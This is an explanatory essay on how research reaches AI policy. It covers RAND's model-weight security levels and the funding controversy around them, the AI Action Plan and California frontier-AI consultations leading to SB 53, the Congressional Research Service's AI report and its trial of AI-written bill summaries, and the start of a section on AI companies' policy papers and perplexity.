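The levels are harder to trace in American policy. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for RAND, outlines a law that would make developers of high-risk models meet security standards. Its summary proposes basing the requirements on future standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, and doesn't mention SL1 to SL5.

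### Why companies and officials took up a numbered scale

General security frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money. But if a theft could endanger the public, outsiders need to know what the company means by good security. RAND therefore wanted a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers". With its security levels, an official can write "SL3" into a draft without knowing which authentication system to require, and an engineer can look up what it involves.

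The timing also helped, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that promised stronger safeguards for more capable models, but RAND found that such policies had no concrete security plans. RAND designed the levels to fill that gap, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with policies of this kind. Some likely users had also helped with the report. RAND thanks Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, then the security chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cybersecurity adviser.

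A number can also make security sound more settled than it is. RAND did not set up a body to certify that a company has reached a level, and its scale doesn't specify which models need which level. Google chose the levels for its own models. The term "security level" can confuse security specialists too, because ISA/IEC 62443, an older standard for industrial control systems, already has numbered security levels.

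The scale also covers only part of the problem. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design it for models that speed up AI research, but uses it as "the most useful reference in this area". A later RAND report deals with algorithmic insights, the ideas that let a developer train a better model. A thief could steal these insights without accessing the weights.

### Two named reviewers

RAND describes its quality checks as "robust and exacting". For *Securing AI Model Weights*, it used two peer reviewers: Josh Wallin of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND. It lists them separately from the other people it thanks, so readers know who reviewed the report. Academic journals usually keep reviewers anonymous, which makes it easier for them to be blunt but prevents readers from judging their expertise or independence. RAND doesn't publish the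 reviews, so readers can't see what Wallin and Vermeer objected to or whether Nevo's team changed anything in response.

Half of this review came from inside the organisation, and the pool of suitable reviewers seems small. Vermeer also reviewed the report on algorithmic insights. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, was one of the two reviewers for Mitch and colleagues. He would know which proposals an agency could carry out, but he had also helped make the policies that RAND was trying to improve.

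The reviewers missed at least one small error: the methods chapter says there were 32 interviews, and the conclusion says 31. RAND revised the report in June 2024 to add acknowledgements, fix the formatting and extend an appendix, but left both numbers unchanged.

### How a long report becomes a short one

RAND published an interim version of the report in 2023. Companies could therefore start using the analysis while Nevo's team was still consulting experts. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the interim version identified about 40 methods of theft, and the final report lists 38.

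When the full report was ready, RAND summarised it for policy readers in an email newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). In August, Nevo discussed it at length with Rodriguez and Harris in the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024).

A policy brief has to leave out most of the evidence and keep whatever helps an official choose. The summary by Mitch and colleagues does this well. It takes four ways of governing AI security and rates each on three criteria:

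| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Spares industry from burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Approval of developers for federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

A legislative aide could explain this table to a senator in two minutes, but it leaves out details that matter. The ratings for security and compliance are the same in every row, so the choice is between security and the burden on industry. According to the text, self-regulation imposes no burden at all, while certified companies would still face audits. The table doesn't show this difference. It rates self-regulation as no less burdensome than certification and less effective, which makes it look pointless. The ratings are judgements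 based on interviews, case studies of seven other security regimes and a literature review, and an aide who has only the table can't tell how firm they are.

Briefs can come out much faster if they explain an existing document. The Commission released the EU code on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published an explainer on the code's safety chapter the same month.

Oral briefings and testimony leave even less room. A witness at a congressional hearing usually has about five minutes, which is enough to say that a company at SL3 might keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. The disagreement among the experts would probably come up only if a member of Congress asked about it.

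### The dispute over RAND's donors

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) describes Brendan Bordelon's reporting for Politico. Some RAND employees worried that the organisation had become a way to get the ideas of effective altruism into policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and many of its supporters prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. RAND had taken money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supports the movement. The foundation had given RAND $15 million that year, according to Liberty Nation, an opinion site that drew on Politico's story.

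An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", because it had been the first to recommend key provisions rather than just helping officials draft their own. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that the organization's purpose is to research important current topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

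Hiday fairly described what think tanks do, and officials often need outsiders to suggest provisions on technical subjects. But he didn't answer the employees' worry about whose priorities RAND was promoting. Open Philanthropy's priorities and RAND's expertise overlapped here, because the order's reporting duty covered the protection of models, which RAND was studying at the time. Without the foundation's money, RAND might have recommended the same rule, though it might also have had fewer people working on AI.

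The argument continued in 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about AI fellows whose home organisations had outside funders. He suggested that the fellows were shaping policy to benefit those funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports Cruz's letters and notes that Buchanan and Jason Matheny, a White House official who later became RAND's president, both had ties to CSET. But it cautions that these ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions.

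RAND's funding disclosures have since become more specific. *Securing AI Model Weights* came out five months after Politico's story and attributes its funding only to "gifts from RAND supporters". The 2025 report by Mitch and colleagues names Open Philanthropy and adds that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Knowing the donor's name lets a reader compare the foundation's interests with RAND's choice of subjects. The claim about influence is much harder to check from outside, because showing that a donor had changed a conclusion would require early drafts or internal messages.

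Donors can influence what officials hear by paying for work on the risks that worry them, so they rarely need to change researchers' conclusions. Even if the findings are entirely honest, officials will hear more about stolen model weights than about problems that no donor has chosen to fund.

A funding statement also leaves out interests other than funding. Dan Lahav, one of Nevo's co-authors, ran Pattern Labs (now Irregular), an AI security company that could gain customers if AI developers tried to reach SL3 or SL4. RAND gives Lahav's affiliation in a footnote but doesn't explain what the company does. The acknowledgements list Holden Karnofsky among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy, but don't mention that he co-founded Open Philanthropy, so only readers who recognised his name would have noticed the connection.

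## Government consultations in Washington and California

Governments often ask for outside advice before they settle a policy. Anyone can respond without an editor's approval, but officials may not read the submission. In 2025 the White House received about 10,000 comments on its plans for AI, while a group of experts advising California's governor received just over 60. The California group had a much clearer influence on law, although it is hard to tell how much the comments contributed.

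### What an agency owes its commenters

To issue a binding rule, an American agency usually has to follow notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and explains its final decision. It must respond to significant comments, roughly those that would require a change to the rule if they were right. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores one.

A request for information usually comes before officials have drafted anything, and it creates no duty to answer. If an engineer objects that a deadline for reporting AI accidents is too short for a proper investigation, the agency has to defend or change the deadline in a rulemaking, but it doesn't have to respond after a request for information. Neither the White House's AI plan nor California's report went through rulemaking, so nobody had to reply to the commenters.

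### 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office published a request for information on 6 February and took comments until 15 March. The plan's purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the page where NITRD, a federal research office, posted the replies. The White House released all 10,068 comments on 24 April. Five days later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, launched a tool for analysing their recommendations, which it announced in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

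*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examines who made submissions and what they wanted. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set.

| Group | Comments |
|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 |
| Small Tech, including venture capital firms | 249 |
| Civil Society | 9,318 |
| Discarded as unserious, off-topic or vague | 485 |

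The "Civil Society" category covers nearly everyone else, including private individuals, universities and charities as well as trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Its 97 per cent share of the usable comments therefore doesn't show that campaigners dominated the consultation.

The model also gave most comments two labels from a list of six "worldviews". An accelerationist, for example, wants fast development with little regulation, while a safety advocate worries most about catastrophic risks. In a trial, the labels from Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo matched about 99 per cent of the time for sender type and 85 per cent for worldview. The final prompt listed the 16 Big Tech companies by name, which made sender types easier to match, and matching labels can still be wrong.

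The prompt also shaped the results by telling the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership against foreign competitors, even though companies often use that argument to oppose regulation. The filter removed some comments that flatly opposed AI, including one that called it a "huckster scam", so the study slightly undercounts hostility. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) later warned in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial language models' readings of AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model. The 2025 study prints its full prompt and shares its data, so anyone can rerun the sorting with other instructions.

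Its main findings rest partly on the close reading and are probably sound. Companies agreed that America should lead in AI, and many wanted a single federal policy to replace differing state laws, but they disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Unlike most of the companies, Anthropic asked for mandatory safety tests. Civil rights and digital rights groups wanted bias audits, ways for injured people to seek redress, and freedom for states to experiment. Another 463 comments had too little policy detail to be given a second label. They were mostly hostile, and many described training AI on copyrighted work as theft.

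### Requests that reappeared in the plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, by the privacy association IAPP, explains that the plan doesn't bind federal agencies, but that three executive orders issued with it do. The table compares the plan with six requests that Carvão and colleagues describe.

| Request | Who made it | The July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Steers federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules |
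| Support for openly released models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Encourages them |
| Required tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Government tests in partnership with developers |
| A centre for sharing information on AI security threats | True Ventures, an investment firm | Creates one |
| Enforceable bias audits | The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition | Nothing similar |
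| Protection for copyrighted work | Many individuals | Nothing |

A match between a comment and the plan shows that someone had put the idea to the government before the plan came out. Officials may still have got the idea elsewhere, because large companies also talk to them privately. The broadest matches are the weakest evidence of influence. Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to AI, so the plan would probably have favoured light regulation even if nobody had commented.

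The threat-sharing centre is better evidence because the request was so specific, but officials could have copied the centres that banks and power companies already had. To settle the question, a researcher would need a draft of the plan from before the consultation, or an official willing to say where the idea came from.

The items missing from the plan are better evidence of how officials weighed the replies. If they had counted comments like votes, the plan would surely have dealt with copyright. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan and found that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns. Individuals wrote more about AI's effect on their lives, which the plan covers less. This agrees with the table, but topics are a crude measure because they don't distinguish a company that wants a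 data centre from a neighbour who wants to stop it.

### Who wrote the California report

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned California's report in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) names three authors: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They led the work, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits 23 people. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

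Nineteen of the 23 authors worked at Stanford or Berkeley, as did eleven of the 24 named experts who reviewed the draft. Markus Anderljung was also a reviewer. None of the authors lists an AI company as an employer, although Li runs one, World Labs.

The Joint California Policy Working Group released its draft report on 18 March 2025. AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes the comment form, which had five questions. The deadline was 8 April, according to Computing Community Consortium's *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (2025), so commenters had three weeks. Academics, companies and non-profits sent most of the replies.

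The final version, published on 17 June, has a section on the criticisms and the changes. Some commenters wanted a stronger rejection of thresholds based on computing power, and the authors sharpened their warning against relying on compute alone. They added a discussion of whether forcing companies to disclose information violates the right to free speech. They also clarified that their proposed "safe harbour" would protect outside researchers who test AI models, not the companies that make them.

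Some other critics objected to the report's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already publish a good deal about safety. The authors kept the comparisons but wrote that they didn't mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives.

Outsiders cannot trace a particular change to a particular comment, because Bommasani and colleagues summarise the comments without naming the senders and attribute the revisions jointly to feedback, further review and the pace of AI development.

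### What the report used as evidence

The authors based their account of AI's abilities and risks largely on the *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts. They used history to argue for acting before all the evidence is in. Oil companies, for example, had documented the risks of climate change in their own research, so a government that relies on an industry's public statements may learn of a danger too late.

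The report relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index for evidence that AI companies disclose too little. Developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. Bommasani and Percy Liang, two of the report's authors, had helped create the index. The report's case for transparency therefore depends heavily on its own authors' earlier work, though that doesn't make the scores wrong.

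The final version also has newer evidence from the companies. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in a test of virology knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence of danger had grown since March. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, later used that passage to promote the bill, as his office's *What They Are Saying* shows.

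### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the draft report. The bill already protected whistleblowers by February, so that idea did not come from the report. In July, Wiener amended the bill to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, about fifteen weeks after the report came out.

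The law praises the working group by name and repeats some of the report's sentences almost word for word. For example, the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the report's advice to "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". This is much stronger evidence of influence than the wording Biden's executive order shared with the 2023 paper on frontier AI, because the order cited no source.

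Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key ways to increase transparency. The law repeats their sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model |
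| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Encourage independent testing and protect the testers | Large developers must describe any use of outside evaluators, but need not hire them |
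| Don't define who is covered by compute alone, and keep the definition up to date | Compute alone triggers the basic duties; revenue above $500 million triggers the rest; a state department reviews the definitions every year |

The outcome in the last row went partly against the experts' advice. They had also warned against generic measures of company size, which could miss small but important developers. But the annual review uses three of their tests for a good threshold: whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how hard the measurement is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

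Much of the narrowing came after June. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The report gave Wiener respected support for a bill built on transparency, but legislators still removed or weakened the parts that companies disliked most.

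### Three drafts in Brussels

The EU consulted in more rounds when it produced its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Almost a thousand people and organisations took part. Independent experts, including Anderljung, led the writing and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could comment on each draft before the final code appeared on 10 July 2025.

Repeated drafts let commenters see whether their suggestions were adopted and try again if they weren't. They also help outsiders see when a provision changed. For example, the minimum security level from RAND's scale was apparently in the third draft but is missing from the final code. California published only one draft, so people who objected in April had no later draft to comment on.

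More rounds also favour people with time to comment. Participants had about two weeks to respond to the first draft, which is manageable for a company with a policy team but difficult for a small charity. The Commission also held separate workshops for model developers. No public draft appeared in the last four months, when the bargaining may well have been hardest.

### Writing a comment officials can use

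A useful comment opens with its request, so that an official with hundreds of comments to read can find it quickly. It identifies the question or passage it concerns and, if there is a draft, supplies replacement wording. It also says which agency could act and whether that agency would need a new law. In a rulemaking, it should explain why its objection would change the rule, since the agency can pass over remarks that wouldn't.

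True Ventures' submission asked for a threat-sharing centre, a type of institution that officials already knew and that an agency could set up without Congress. The plan later included one, though the submission may not have been the reason. The submission also asked for limits on AI companies' liability, which would probably have required legislation, and the plan contains no such limits.

Evidence is most useful if officials can check it easily. In its comment on the California draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, cited the transparency index, in which developers' average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Bommasani would already have known these figures. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock et al., 2025) has a separate section on liability and insurance with named authors, which makes it easy to pass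 to the right person. LawAI also made the submission public, so it could reach readers beyond the working group. Gabriel Weil co-wrote the liability section, but SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

### Campaigns and mass-produced comments

An open consultation is easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and a single student who opposed the repeal sent more than 7 million.

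Many of those fake comments used identical or similar text, which made them easier to spot. A language model can now write a million different comments, and a detector for AI-written text would wrongly flag some people who had only used a chatbot to tidy their English. Checking names would catch invented people but would also discourage whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous.

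Organised comments can be sincere. If a union of illustrators gives its members a template, the thousand people who send it may all mean what it says. Officials can reasonably treat the template as one argument, while noting that a thousand people cared enough to send it. The exact count matters little, because neither a rulemaking nor a request for information is a vote. The greater danger is that officials receive so many comments that they miss the one that points out a real mistake.

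California avoided the problem by aiming its form at experts. It received some 60 replies, few enough to read properly, but ordinary residents sent very few of them, despite the governor's claim of "robust public participation". Washington heard from thousands of individuals but apparently gave their main complaint little weight.

The White House released the comments but never explained how it had used them. California explained its changes but didn't release the comments, although some commenters posted their own. Publishing both the comments and an explanation would let outsiders check whether officials had answered the best objections, and would require little more than a web page.

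## Research services for legislators and a report to Congress on regulating AI

Many legislatures employ researchers who write for politicians of every party. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress in Washington, has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1, a political news and data service. On 4 June 2025, CRS published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), a 27-page overview numbered R48555, by Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy.

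### Options without a recommendation

Harris describes AI rules in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and China, then says Congress could leave agencies to apply existing law to AI, require impact assessments or outside audits, support American AI development, or coordinate its rules with other countries. Harris recommends none of these options, and typically introduces one with "Congress might consider".

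The passage on compute thresholds is typical. Harris reports that by May 2025 many models had passed 10²⁵ operations but only one, xAI's Grok-3, had passed 10²⁶. Harris adds that rules aimed at the technology itself might allow more targeted oversight but might also be rigid and miss new risks, and doesn't recommend for or against them. Legislators on either side could use the count of models, much as both sides can use an NBER estimate.

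R48555 is less helpful where the two sides disagree about facts. Supporters of broad regulation think it would make people trust AI more and so help innovation. Opponents think it would stifle innovation, particularly at small companies. A study of whether start-ups left a state after it regulated AI, for example, could narrow that disagreement, but Harris mostly reports the two claims.

Choosing what to cover also takes judgement, however balanced the wording. R48555 mentions existential risk only in a quotation from a Stanford report. It doesn't mention the moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed in May, though it does cover the complaint behind the moratorium, that companies face a patchwork of state rules. CRS may have analysed the moratorium elsewhere, including in confidential memos.

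### What the 170 footnotes cite

The table assigns each footnote in the Congressional Research Service report to one group by the first source it cites. Official texts count as official even if someone else hosts or translates them. Testimony in a hearing record also counts as official.

| First source in the footnote | Footnotes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and official documents | 109 | 64% |
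| Think tanks, university centres and other non-profits | 17 | 10% |
| Other CRS products | 14 | 8% |
| News outlets and magazines | 10 | 6% |
| Companies, law firms and business groups | 9 | 5% |
| Academic and law journals | 5 | 3% |
| Preprints | 1 | 1% |
| None (explanation only) | 5 | 3% |

The rule undercounts outside research somewhat, because some footnotes cite an official document first and then a think-tank paper. But the count for journals would be low under any rule. The five footnotes in the journal row cite four articles, one of them twice, and a fifth article appears later in a footnote that starts with a UN report. No footnote cites an NBER paper, a security journal or a computer science conference.

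The one preprint is "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, which Harris labels "non-peer reviewed". Harris cites it only to show that 10²⁶ operations was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. The preprint also discusses licensing AI developers at length, but Harris cites Sam Altman's Senate testimony for that idea.

Harris gave other outside work more space. Harris quotes Florence G'sell's Stanford report for several sentences on the danger of waiting for perfect information before regulating. Three footnotes cite a *Lawfare* article by Ruby Scanlon on China's AI industry. Harris also uses Stanford's AI Index, a CSET analysis of a Chinese draft law, and an article on China's rules from *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. All of these are free online.

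### Requests, memos and public reports

Congress set up CRS's predecessor in 1914 to answer reference questions, and in 1970 gave it the larger job of analysing policy. Most of its work starts with a request from a member or a committee. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, from a newsletter about Congress, gives these figures from the CRS annual report for fiscal 2024:

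| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Custom responses to congressional offices | 75,000 |
| Bill summaries | 6,500 |
| Confidential memos | 2,500 |
| In-person consultations | 1,850 |
| Updates to reports | 1,700 |
| New reports | About 1,000 |

That is about 140 custom responses for each of the 535 members of Congress, and 75 for every new report. Some of the categories may overlap, and the figures measure how busy CRS is, not whether its work is useful. But they show that public reports like R48555 are a small part of what CRS writes.

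According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from full committee hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, CRS director Karen Donfried gave the example of an office that wants a fully cited memo sooner than anyone could write it. An analyst may phone to ask what the member most urgently needs to know, then give a shorter answer, which still has to be accurate. Donfried also promised members that "no one is ever going to know" what they had asked, so a researcher whose paper shapes a confidential memo will probably never find out.

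Peers, supervisors, division managers and a central review office review drafts internally, according to staff union testimony quoted in First Branch Forecast. Small errors can still get through. R48555 says the White House received more than 8,700 comments on its AI plan, although the White House had released all 10,068 about six weeks earlier. It also gives the wrong number for one executive order and the wrong date for another, though it gives both correctly elsewhere.

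For many years the public could get CRS reports only indirectly. CRS now publishes its non-confidential reports under a 2018 law (cited in a library record for Congressional Research Service, *Fiscal year 2025 immigration court data*, 2026). In March 2025 the Library of Congress added them to Congress.gov, the official site for legislation, which now has over 13,500 CRS products (Library of Congress, 2026).

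### Whether neutrality weakens the analysis

Staff at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) used to publish scholarly work and speak at conferences much like academics. In 2004, a management memo told them to be neutral when speaking in public, and staff complained that this meant reaching no conclusions. In 2006, an analyst accurately described a CRS report on whistleblowers to a journalist. A committee chair objected, and the analyst later moved to another part of the Library of Congress. In 2012, CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members of Congress disliked its findings.

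First Branch Forecast tells these stories and quotes Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, who recalls that CRS for a time told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2019 the president of the union, the Congressional Research Employees Association, testified that managers' fear of objections from members had led analysts to scale back ambitious work. Some had to report what others had said instead of offering a new synthesis. The Congressional Research Service (2023) told Congress that the union negotiates how managers appraise staff. An analyst's supervisor may therefore both review a draft and rate its author, which gives the author another reason to be careful.

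The case for caution is that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) is useful only while both parties trust it. It describes its staff as shared by all of Congress and promises to examine "all sides of an issue". Its managers also remember that after Republicans won the House in 1994, Speaker Newt Gingrich cut CRS staff by more than 20 per cent and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. An analyst whose findings anger one party could put the whole service's budget at risk.

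The better arguments support the critics on letting CRS draw conclusions and the defenders on keeping it from making recommendations. An analyst can say which of two claims has better evidence without saying how to vote. Under the 1970 law, CRS's job includes helping Congress judge whether a proposal is advisable, and R48555 does less than that. The tax report is a useful test because CRS survived after eventually reissuing it with softer language but the same conclusions.

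However, much of this evidence is old and comes from former employees and the union. The newsletter's publisher, the American Governance Institute (AGI), also campaigns for change. Before the June 2026 hearing, AGI (2026) urged the House committee to press CRS to become more open while protecting its confidential work. Donfried took over in 2024, and even according to First Branch Forecast, it is hard to tell whether the culture has changed.

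### How congressional staff look for answers

Good data on how legislators use research is scarce, partly because Congress discourages its staff from answering surveys. Avey and Desch surveyed national security officials rather than congressional staff. In 2017 the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) surveyed 157 people about how Parliament uses research, but did not observe them at work.

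First Branch Forecast interviewed congressional staff for a software project and describes them as too pressed for time to search one official website after another. What they need depends on their experience, their deadline and whether they want to learn about a subject or find support for an opinion they already hold. The Congressional Research Service's site gets nearly a million hits a year, but staff don't usually start there, and long reports take time to open and judge. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended giving staff a single place to ask questions, with someone there who knows all the sources.

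Chatbots now partly fill that role. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that a summary of one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendments reached a House committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said afterward that "most staff" use AI. A chatbot is fast and available at any hour, but an aide who relies on one may not know which sources it used.

### The test of AI-written bill summaries

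CRS has a large backlog of bill summaries, which explain what a bill does and how it would change existing law. Twelve analysts write them. At the 2024 rate, that is about 540 summaries per analyst a year, or more than two every working day. FedScoop reported in 2024 that Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, hoped AI would soon help with the work.

Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that six language models had produced 3,000 summaries and that CRS found less than 3 per cent of them acceptable. Donfried reported the same result to the House committee on 25 June 2026 and explained that CRS had judged the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

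Members were "stunned", according to FedScoop, and Representative Julie Johnson took the result as a warning against trusting AI. But the test is weak evidence about the AI of 2026. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that CRS used free versions of popular tools and that Donfried's written testimony dates the test to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. FedScoop describes a test over two years. Either way, much stronger models had come out by the time of the hearing. CRS has also not explained how it prompted the models or how each one scored. Six models summarising all of the roughly 1,000 bills would have produced about 6,000 summaries, so each model apparently covered only some of the bills.

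CRS has since turned to smaller tasks, such as using software to identify which bills are heading for a vote so that analysts can summarise those first. It plans to spend 12 months in fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, and some of the models will be out of date before it finishes.

The Library also requested $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). CRS wants another $1.6 million, partly to hire five specialists. An in-house platform would allow the use of confidential material, which can't safely be put into a free chatbot. Newlen warned senators that the plan would very likely be obsolete if work didn't start in fiscal 2027.

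AI output still needs checking, even as models improve. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that congressional staff now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the House's lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than it took to write them. Writing a law is harder than summarising one, but an error in an official summary could mislead every office that relies on it.

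### The research services in Brussels and London

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) publishes its reports and holds online briefings. Its best-known work on AI is probably Tambiama Madiega's briefing on the AI Act, which follows the law through the legislative process. EPRS first issued it in 2021 and was still updating it in September 2024. EPRS briefings carry a standard notice that the author is solely responsible for the content.

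Harris adapted the briefing's diagram of the Act's risk categories for R48555 and cited the briefing on the Act's requirements for large models. Harris also cited a reading list from the House of Commons Library. If one of these services uses a researcher's work, that work may therefore reach another legislature without the researcher contacting anyone there.

POST writes short briefings for members of both Houses of the UK Parliament. In January 2024 it published the POSTnote *Policy implications of artificial intelligence*. Staff base POSTnotes on published research and interviews, and outside experts review them before publication. First Branch Forecast calls POST the "gold standard in public openness and two-way engagement". External review could have caught the small mistakes in R48555, but CRS would find it hard to arrange a review of a memo due the next day, and it couldn't show a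 confidential request to outsiders.

### Reaching the analysts

POST is the easiest of the three for an outside researcher to work with, because it needs experts for interviews and to review its drafts. At CRS, a researcher has to find the right analyst. Reports name their authors, and R48555 also refers readers to colleagues who cover related subjects, such as Paul Tierno on finance and Ling Zhu on data centres. Harris and Rachael Roan keep a list of CRS's AI publications.

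A useful message would be short, link to a free copy of the research, and identify the passage in a current report that the research would correct or add to. CRS updates more reports than it writes from scratch, so an analyst may be able to use a correction fairly soon. For example, someone could have sent Harris the correct number of comments on the AI plan.

The analyst may not reply. First Branch Forecast complains that some CRS staff avoid outsiders on the ground that the service "has no public mission", and an analyst can't reveal that a member has just asked about the same subject. A researcher who already knows a congressional office could suggest that it ask CRS to assess the work. The office would then get an independent opinion of the research, though the researcher might never see that opinion.

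## Policy papers by AI companies and the 2026 proposal to limit AI capability

AI companies publish most of their policy papers on their own websites, without an outside editor, so they can release a paper as soon as their executives approve it. They have data and technical knowledge that nobody else has, but they also gain or lose money from the policies they discuss. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with data and objections.

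### Five kinds of company publication

| Type | Purpose | Who approves it, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal | Argue for a rule or agreement | The executives who sign it |
| Safety framework | Promise safeguards for more capable models | The company, sometimes its board |
| Risk report | Estimate the danger from existing models | The company, which also decides what to redact |
| Consultation reply | Influence one government decision | The company |
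| Economic research | Measure how people use AI and what it does to the economy | The company, and NBER for papers in its series |

Companies seldom explain their approval procedures. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, signed the November proposal together with the company, so readers know who took responsibility for it but not who checked it. Anthropic has been more specific about its safety framework. Changes to the 2024 version required approval from the company's board, which first had to consult a trust that elects some of the directors.

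A company can also weaken its promises. The third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint about this version from AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

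### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to measure AI capability by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product, 1/64, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might have given each word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2.

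Researchers usually work with the logarithm. For N words or parts of words, with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

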